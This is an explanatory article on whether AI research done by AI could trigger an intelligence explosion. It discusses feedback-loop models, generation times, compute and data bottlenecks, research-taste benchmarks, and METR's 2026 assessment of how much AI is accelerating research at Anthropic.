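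*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for combining loops. Each loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, and the total is the sum across loops. If the total is above 1, progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds more human researchers or computing power from outside.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that making software 1% better speeds up further software improvement by 0.9%. This loop has a strength of 0.9, which is below 1, so progress fizzles. Now suppose the better software also raises economic output by 0.3%, and every extra 1% of output pays for enough research to speed up software improvement by 0.5%. This second loop has a strength of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Together the loops total 1.05, so progress accelerates, although neither loop would be enough alone.

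In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues fully automated software research and automated 5% of research in other sectors. The simulated economy reached a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks, which are inputs whose shortage holds back everything else, didn't change this result as long as automation spread to new tasks fast enough. That is a big condition, because it largely assumes what sceptics such as Hanson doubt, that AI will keep taking over the remaining tasks quickly.

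The simulation also starts with software research already fully automated, so its six years don't begin in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calibration to the present and found that the loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger.

Their paper also gives a reason not to extend any of these curves too far: λ and β needn't stay constant. If AI gets very good at some parts of research while people still have to do the rest, extra AI labour will help less and less. Progress could accelerate for a year, then slow down once human work becomes the bottleneck.

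### One generation at a time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so each gain in efficiency immediately helps produce the next. In reality, a better training method doesn't speed up research until somebody has used it to train an AI and put that AI to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it changes what the models predict.

If an AI's ability A grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², starting at A = 1 and with six months as the unit of time, A reaches infinity after exactly six months. If the AI instead adds A² to its ability only at the end of each six-month generation, A is 2 after six months, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and it is above 10 trillion after three years. This growth still eventually outpaces any exponential, but A is finite on every date because only a finite number of generations have finished by then.

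With a fixed generation time, there is no singularity, however much each AI improves on the last. Singular growth requires infinitely many generations before some date, so the generations have to get shorter, and fast enough that their total time is finite. If they take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, all of them together take 12 months. If they take 6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 months and so on (6 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on), they also shrink towards zero, but the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

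If the generations shorten fast enough, ability would reach infinity in a finite time even if each generation added only one point.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple explosion of this kind in 1985. Suppose AIs do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AIs then run on the new computers and think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed can become infinite in a finite time even if it doesn't double with each generation of computers. It can grow with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first and the twentieth is 400 times as fast. But if speed grows only in proportion to the generation number, so that the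 tenth generation is ten times as fast as the first, it doesn't become infinite in a finite time.

Solomonoff's story leaves out that faster chips have taken more and more researchers and money to develop, and that a factory needs time to produce each new generation, however quickly the designers think.

Software has shorter loops. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements soon if the model itself doesn't change. Retraining the model takes months. Forethought argued that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still put ten times as much effective computing into it. This could work for several generations. But Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can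 get arbitrarily close to zero, and he expects each kind of loop to have some minimum length.

He describes how an intelligence explosion might go if there is such a minimum:

1. AI takes over more of the research, generations get shorter, and growth speeds up.
2. Generations reach their minimum length. If each still improves ability by the same percentage, growth becomes a steady exponential, though a much faster one than human researchers managed.
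3. Ability approaches some limit and levels off.

A fast takeoff is still possible, since a superintelligence only has to be much better than people, not infinitely better. Suppose ability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, and so on up to 120% in the twelfth. By the end of the year it is about 310 times its starting level, but this pattern never leads to a singularity. Even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no acceleration afterwards, would produce a decade of ordinary progress each year.

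The generation time makes the most extreme predictions less plausible. If training a new model takes three months, a thousandfold gain in six months has to come from two generations, each about 32 times as good as the last. Anyone who expects the whole takeoff to last a week needs to explain which improvement loop is short enough and why its gains wouldn't run out. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. This seems sensible, because without those figures it is hard to tell how many rounds of improvement fit into a year.

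He is less hopeful about spotting an explosion from the growth figures alone. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on the whole curve, and faster growth in one stretch can make up for slow growth in another. Measured returns above 1 are some evidence for an explosion, but no finite set of measurements can confirm it or rule it out unless the form of the equation is known.

### Efficiency is not intelligence

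All of these results are about A, which in most of the models is efficiency. A thousandfold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run a thousand times as many copies of an AI, but no copy has to be cleverer than the original. Ord says that the standard model therefore describes an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion".

The history of language models shows how much gains in efficiency can differ from gains in usefulness. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or more than nine doublings of efficiency. A developer who used the whole gain to train GPT-2 with less computing would still have a model that could barely hold a conversation. Developers mostly used such gains to train more capable models instead. Those models are far more useful,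 but the efficiency figure doesn't measure how much more.

Ord treats the standard model as something of a lower bound, because AIs could also research how to make themselves more intelligent, and presumably would if that helped more. The argument is reasonable, but it shows only that an explosion in efficiency might understate what happens. It doesn't show by how much, and no point on the curve marks the arrival of superintelligence.

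Some models try to include capability. Forethought counts a new ability as one doubling if it raises an AI's total intellectual output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This definition is clear but hard to apply, and Forethought itself asks how anyone could measure the progress from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, which was much better at useful conversation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives efficiency and capability separate returns, and its condition for an explosion depends on whichever one is limiting progress. This improves on treating them as one number, but it still requires measuring both.

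Another problem with measuring intelligence directly is that it has no natural scale. For example, a chess program that gains 100 rating points every year is improving at a steady rate on the rating scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent are growing exponentially, because the ratings are logarithmic. A claim that AI progress is "accelerating" can therefore be true on one scale and false on another, even if everyone agrees about what the AI can do.

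Singular growth is less sensitive to this, because when a number goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But some scales can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks an AI can reliably complete by how long they would take a person. If an AI stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind, its score would be infinite, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at anything else the tasks didn't test.

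Gains in efficiency also may not improve AI equally at everything. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems with answers that a computer can check. Ord points out that unlimited computing power might not help much in areas without a clear way to score answers. An efficiency explosion could then run its full course and produce an AI that is astonishingly good at mathematics and programming but still worse than people at other things.

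Finally, every real growth curve levels off somewhere. Silicon chips have physical limits, neural networks may have limits that some other design wouldn't, and training data may lack information that an AI would need. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn some facts and couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead. The first self-improving AI might get stuck long before it reached any of these limits, because of flaws in its own design.

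Forethought gives two reasons to think that the ceiling is well above human level. Humans were the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, so it would be a coincidence if they were also close to the maximum. And the first AIs able to automate AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training has a lot of room to improve. These are good arguments that people are not at the limit, but they give less indication of how far beyond people an AI could get on the chips that exist when the explosion begins. That distance can't be calculated from λ and β. With the same exponent of 1.3, AI could reach ten times its starting efficiency or a billion times before progress slows.

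## What could stall AI research that is done by AI?

The curves in the last section rise because better AI supplies more researchers, perhaps millions. But these researchers need chips for their experiments, data for their models and time for training runs to finish.

Taken literally, Jones's equation implies that a thousandfold increase in researchers would immediately make research almost a thousand times faster. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because the copies would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

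### A hundred cooks and one oven

Suppose a kitchen has one cook and one oven, and the owner hires 99 more cooks. If the kitchen sells only bread, output soon stops rising because the oven is full, but output can keep rising for much longer if the cooks can make salads instead. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another.

A standard formula applies the same idea to research:

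Output = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour. Both start at 1, so output does too. Now labour rises a hundredfold while K stays at 1. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 5)², or about 30. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005), or just under 2. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L.)

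| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case output has a ceiling however much labour is added. Even in the most favourable row, a million times the labour gives only a quarter of a million times the output.

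A ceiling needn't prevent a fast takeoff, though. A decade of AI progress would take less than four months at 32 times the present speed, and five years at twice the present speed.

The formula also gives the two inputs equal weight at the start, which is a guess. A company with plenty of chips and too few people to use them well would gain more from extra labour than the table suggests.

### Two answers from the same companies

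Sceptics argue that people find out what works in AI mainly by running experiments, which take computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI have pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. If the same figure applied to labour and computing power in AI research, and the two had equal weight, research on the same chips could never go more than five or six times as fast as now.

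Factories are not much like AI companies, so *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The paper examined how the companies' use of computing per employee changed as computing got cheaper relative to staff. If a 10% fall in the price of computing relative to staff leads companies to use about 20% more computing per employee, the elasticity is about 2. If they use 5% more, it is about 0.5.

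Their first calculation used raw computing power as the input and gave an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, labour easily replaces computing, and there is no ceiling. Their second calculation instead used the number of near-frontier experiments, which are test runs close in size to the company's biggest training runs, and gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

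The two answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about what the companies were buying. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing and a shrinking share on staff. Raw computing became much cheaper relative to wages, so if that was what the companies wanted, they were shifting to the cheaper option, as buyers do with substitutes. But the biggest models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If the companies wanted those experiments, they were spending a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they can't do without it.

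We can't tell from the data which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one stayed constant, but if it changed much, the second calculation could be badly wrong. In one check, a different way of working out computing prices cut the first elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

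Whitfill and Wu showed that if σ is below 1, software progress explodes in their model only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers alone would be enough to set off an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes the assumption that experiments stay scarce. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so labour and the number of experiments both increase. This argument depends on small experiments remaining informative. It fails if experiments must grow along with the largest models, because a company will also use the efficiency gain to make those models more powerful.

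### Gains that appear only at scale

Some evidence suggests that large experiments do matter. By an earlier estimate, the computing needed to train a language model to a given level fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to its sources. They trained small models, removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more computing the model then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by less than tenfold. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total below a hundredfold.

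Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. In the team's tests, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. When the team extended the curves to the computing budgets of 2023, the reduction reached 352 times. A better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7, also mostly at large scale, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

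Together these changes multiply efficiency by about 3,360, or 11.7 doublings. The two that depend on scale account for 10.4 of the doublings, or 88%.

So a good part of what looks like steady progress from new ideas may have come from a few old ideas that yielded larger gains as computing power grew. If computing power stops growing, that part of the progress stops too. This supports Forethought's decision to lower its estimate of λ/β to account for fixed hardware.

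A company with a fixed stock of chips could still make progress. Its stock would already be enormous, so if it found another idea as good as the Transformer, it would get the large-scale gain straight away. But such an idea would be hard to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea that would greatly improve a huge model may look unimpressive in a small test, or even make the small model worse.

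The study's own result has the same weakness. Its largest models had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the figure of 352 comes from extending curves far beyond that size. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

### Better experiments instead of more

Forethought describes several ways that very abundant AI labour could get round a shortage of chips, and a company needs only one of them to work. Researchers could choose better experiments, run smaller ones, catch bugs before they waste a run and stop failing runs early. They could also put more effort into improvements that need little computing, such as the tools and instructions around a finished model.

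Historical estimates of σ may also be a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, while an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. No company has ever had that much research labour, so nobody has had a reason to reorganise research around it. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that σ is low in the short run because extra workers have to use the existing methods, and rises later when people invent methods that suit the new ratio. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in this way within days or weeks.

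The estimates also cover only an increase in the number of workers, not in their ability. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. In separate interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers guessed that abundant AI labour would speed up progress between 2 and 20 times overall, and stressed their uncertainty.

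Forethought concluded that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. Over that range, computing would hardly slow research until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. Forethought gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise the effective computing behind AI training 100,000-fold in under a year. The lower end of the range for σ rests on a judgement, informed by conversations with researchers, that a ceiling below about 30 times today's speed seems implausible, but a sceptic can accept a lower ceiling.

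*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of this reply directly by measuring research taste, or skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. AI models and 24 human experts worked on eight AI research tasks. Participants could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI wrote the code and ran it on one chip, for up to 40 hours of chip time. On these tasks, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times less computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

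Letting an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer also reduced the chip time it needed to reach the same results. One version had to keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it began writing down in advance which results would make it stop a run.

It is less clear how far this goes. The compute saving of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months. The tasks were small and quick to score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained an invented component, and neither did any of the human ones. The test therefore can't show whether AI would find the next Transformer on a small budget,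 but this result doesn't put the AIs behind the experts either.

Some savings can also be made only once. *ComputeWise* (2026) compared AI research agents with a well-planned schedule on the same simulated chips, using nine tasks chosen because agents kept wasting time on them. The agents took a median of 1.44 times as long to reach an answer. An agent that cut out all the waste would work 1.44 times as fast, but it could not get any faster that way.

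More powerful chips don't always improve AI research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight of an AI agent's research projects on more powerful chips and found no consistent improvement. The agent's average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that poor experiment design, not a lack of computing power, was holding the agent back. That is probably right for this agent, but as AIs get better at designing experiments, computing power could become the limit.

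### Tasks that still need people

If AI could do 90% of the tasks in AI research, and the tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, the human staff could concentrate on the remaining 10%. Research could then go at most ten times as fast, however many AIs did the other 90%.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models a looser limit, in which doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. With the paper's figure for how well tasks replace each other, automating half of them allows at most about 6 times the research output, and automating 90% allows about 370 times. The limit rises only as AI learns to do more of the tasks, and extra copies of the same AI don't change it. Research approaches the limit only if efficiency also improves, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks.

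Both kinds of progress were fast enough for an explosion in 49% of the paper's simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them, so the tasks that need people were usually not the main obstacle. But the paper assumes that these tasks shrink smoothly as AI improves. A single task that remains hard to automate, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, could stall the research for a long time. TasteVal didn't test that skill, because it gave every participant a fixed problem. The simulations also leave out computing for experiments.

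A similar limit applies to the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI is good at improving. If each uses half the computing, making one infinitely efficient only halves the total computing needed. Progress would be rapid for a while, then stall until AI learned to improve the other process, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

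### Data

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote, and adding AI researchers doesn't make people write faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028.

In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an AI can change a training program and measure whether the change helped. It suits biology less well, because an answer may depend on laboratory work that takes weeks, costs money and gives very noisy results.

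Cunningham and colleagues cite researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Some of that progress, such as better filtering of web text, looks like a one-time gain, but AIs may be able to keep making other improvements, such as writing new practice problems with checkable answers. If so, a shortage of data would slow AI down mostly in subjects where it can check its work only against the outside world.

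### Waiting for results

Long training runs limit how quickly one generation of AI can follow another, although developers can also improve an existing model by training it further instead of starting again. Experiments also take time.

Extra researchers don't shorten a chain of experiments if each depends on the last. If a discovery takes ten steps and each step needs a week of computing, it takes ten weeks with one researcher or a million. More chips might let the company test a hundred variants at every step, but it would still have to wait a week for the results before planning the next step.

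Better researchers can skip experiments whose results they can confidently predict. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. Models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by around October 2030.

### Tests that could decide it

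Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of the existing data won't settle much. For example, they measured the research behind language models by counting published papers on language, but those models also rely on ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections, a technique from computer vision. Their central estimates of the returns to research were between about 1.2 and 1.9 across three areas of AI, which is enough for an explosion if labour is all that matters. They also estimated that computing makes up about two thirds of research spending. If σ is 1 and the amount of computing stays fixed, extra labour counts for only a third as much, and the estimates fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

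They recommend experiments instead. A company could give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each team improves the software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, using AI labour to keep the cost down. If teams with ten times the labour and the same chips made several times the progress, that would be strong evidence for the optimists. The sceptics would have strong evidence if the extra labour hardly helped and only teams with more chips pulled ahead.

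A second experiment would test whether the improvements that work best in small models also work best in much larger ones. If they usually do, researchers can save a great deal of computing by comparing ideas in small models. Otherwise, they will have to keep comparing them in large ones.

Company accounts could also help show whether experiments are limiting AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they divide their computing between uses and how much of their research budget goes on computing rather than people. As AI labour gets cheaper, a company that can substitute it for experiments should spend a growing share of its research budget on running AI researchers. If experiments take a growing share instead, they are probably the bottleneck.

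AI labour is already growing fast enough to provide evidence about whether it can speed up software progress without faster growth in chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that runs AI coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If labour grows like this while chips grow at their usual rate, a marked speed-up in software progress would support the optimists, and little change would support the sceptics. Large-scale experiments are harder to arrange, because testing an idea at the frontier takes enough chips for a frontier training run, and only a few companies have them.

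## How much is AI speeding up its own development in 2026?

On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside study of how AI affects research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably the main reason. Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press pointed out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about the technology had until then come from the companies that make it.

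There is now a rough measurement of how much AI is speeding up AI research. An intelligence explosion also requires the speed-up to cause further speed-ups, and nobody has shown that this is happening.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers had access to Anthropic's data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic held back a few things it considered too sensitive.

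The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of tests) into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement also drew on non-public evidence. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times, and the team did not fully agree. They had not expected a marked acceleration, because diminishing returns and the need for ever more computing power seemed to rule one out unless some other input grew remarkably fast.

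Including unreleased models makes a large difference to the estimated speed-up. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

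The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of those models finished training in July, August–September and September–October. These dates are a first hint about the generation time, which Ord wanted companies to disclose. Three models in about four months would be a very short cycle if each model helped to build the next, but they may equally have been overlapping projects.

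Anthropic could redact anything in the report that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

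METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. That judgement deserves some trust. Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR was also free to state its headline conclusions. But its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together, so it probably doesn't contain a decisive answer.

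### What the index measures

Anthropic's index is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method behind it. Every model gets one number for its ability, C, and every benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α (alpha), which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The expected score is then:

Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

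A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 0.2, a model ten points above that should score about 88%, and a model ten points below it should score about 12%. Fitting the curve to thousands of results at once puts models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. This is useful because the best models soon get nearly full marks on old benchmarks, so their scores no longer show which model is better.

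The index assumes that a single number can capture what a model can do. The paper says this "is of course not the case" and defends the assumption mainly as the simplest one to try. A single number works well for ranking models but is less informative about how fast they improve, because different patterns of progress can give the same result. If an index covers two kinds of ability equally, its growth will double if both improve twice as fast, or if one improves three times as fast and the other doesn't speed up.

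The second pattern is a real possibility here. Most of the benchmark tasks are ones that a computer or a language model can grade, and those are also the easiest to train a model on. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, where success is hard to define. It also saw a reason to suspect the opposite error, because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

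Revenue is a cruder measure, but it reflects messy work as well as tidy work. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of the year, perhaps the fastest growth ever for a company of its size. Some of that growth came from taking customers from OpenAI, which can happen without AI as a whole improving any faster.

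The 1.9 figure also depends on how it is calculated. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the benchmarks, which is wider than the published interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. A possible reason, according to METR, is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration is a one-time gain from catching up with rivals.

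Growth on the public index has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. The best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began to spread. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested which best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

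A new training method can therefore raise the pace without starting a feedback loop. METR investigated whether something similar happened at Anthropic in late 2025, and thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role.

### How much of the extra speed comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 100 to 200 on some scale, AI would be responsible for about 80 of the extra 100. Infobae stresses that METR is very uncertain about this number. METR is much more confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration.

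Companies also use computing power for experiments, however, and that may have grown too. The economics writer Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them proportionally more computing power, because otherwise they can't test their extra ideas. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

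Speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and research computing makes it twice as fast. A company would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double the pace without more computing. Once Tadepalli allows for the likely growth in research computing, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%, and he says this result doesn't depend on the exact formula.

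Progress that needed extra chips should not count as evidence when predicting a software-driven intelligence explosion, because such an explosion has to work with a fixed stock of chips. AI still caused the speed-up indirectly if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful.

Anthropic's employees put AI's effect far higher than either estimate. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that.

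METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and one person's productivity is different from a company's. Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour really had become 12 times as productive and research computing hadn't changed, progress would be about 3.9 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. The employees may be overestimating their productivity, or the formula may overstate how much labour can speed up progress without more computing. The polls may also describe October, while the index measures a whole year.

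METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in its May review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way the company framed the questions. It also cited its own research, which had found that people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of the code while the engineer directed and reviewed it. The company said this figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

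Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the figure implies. Researchers also choose problems, plan experiments and interpret results, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. But he found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that researchers became more than twice as productive. In one simple model, research output is proportional to the square root of code if everything else is unchanged, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

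Some of his colleagues disagree with him, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality. If Claude uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, eight times the code is only four times the work, and the simple model gives a factor of 2 instead of 2.8.

So far the gain comes mainly from people working with AI. Staff told METR that AI contributes less when it works alone. In the statement that ETV Bharat published, McCandlish said METR had concluded that the biggest advances in training models still need people. Autonomous work alone would double the pace only if AI did half the research instantly while people did the other half at their old speed. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI reports strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028.

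### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold if it sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the automation of research is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks it already has.

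*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that research had sped up considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

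The uncertainty is too large to tell whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1. If a rule depends on that difference, whoever picks the method mostly decides the outcome.

### Does the speed-up feed itself?

Suppose METR's estimate is exactly right and Anthropic's index now rises by 20 points a year instead of 10 (the figures are invented). The next 100 points would take five years if the pace stays at 20, but two and a half if the pace doubles every year. Both cases begin with the same doubling, and one year of data is hardly enough to tell them apart.

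METR found that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and it saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration, and some forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier in response. But METR had little confidence in its finding about bottlenecks, because its understanding of them changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding. Even if no bottleneck stops progress, one could still keep it from accelerating.

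Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They published on 15 September, seven weeks before METR's report. (The two efforts are not fully independent, since Cunningham and one of his co-authors work at METR.) Their model describes the following loop:

1. Human researchers and AI together find better algorithms.
2. Better algorithms, combined with computing power for training, produce a more capable AI.
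3. The more capable AI helps to find the next algorithms.

By one calculation, AI progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips only if each one-point gain on the Epoch index makes research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of their own productivity gains, the same researchers estimated that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived.

A simplified version shows why there is a threshold. Suppose each new point takes 15% more research than the last because ideas get harder to find. If each point also makes research 9% more productive, the next one takes 1.15 ÷ 1.09, or about 1.055, times as long. After ten points, a point takes about 1.7 times as long as it did at the start. If the productivity gain were 20% per point instead, it would take only about two thirds as long.

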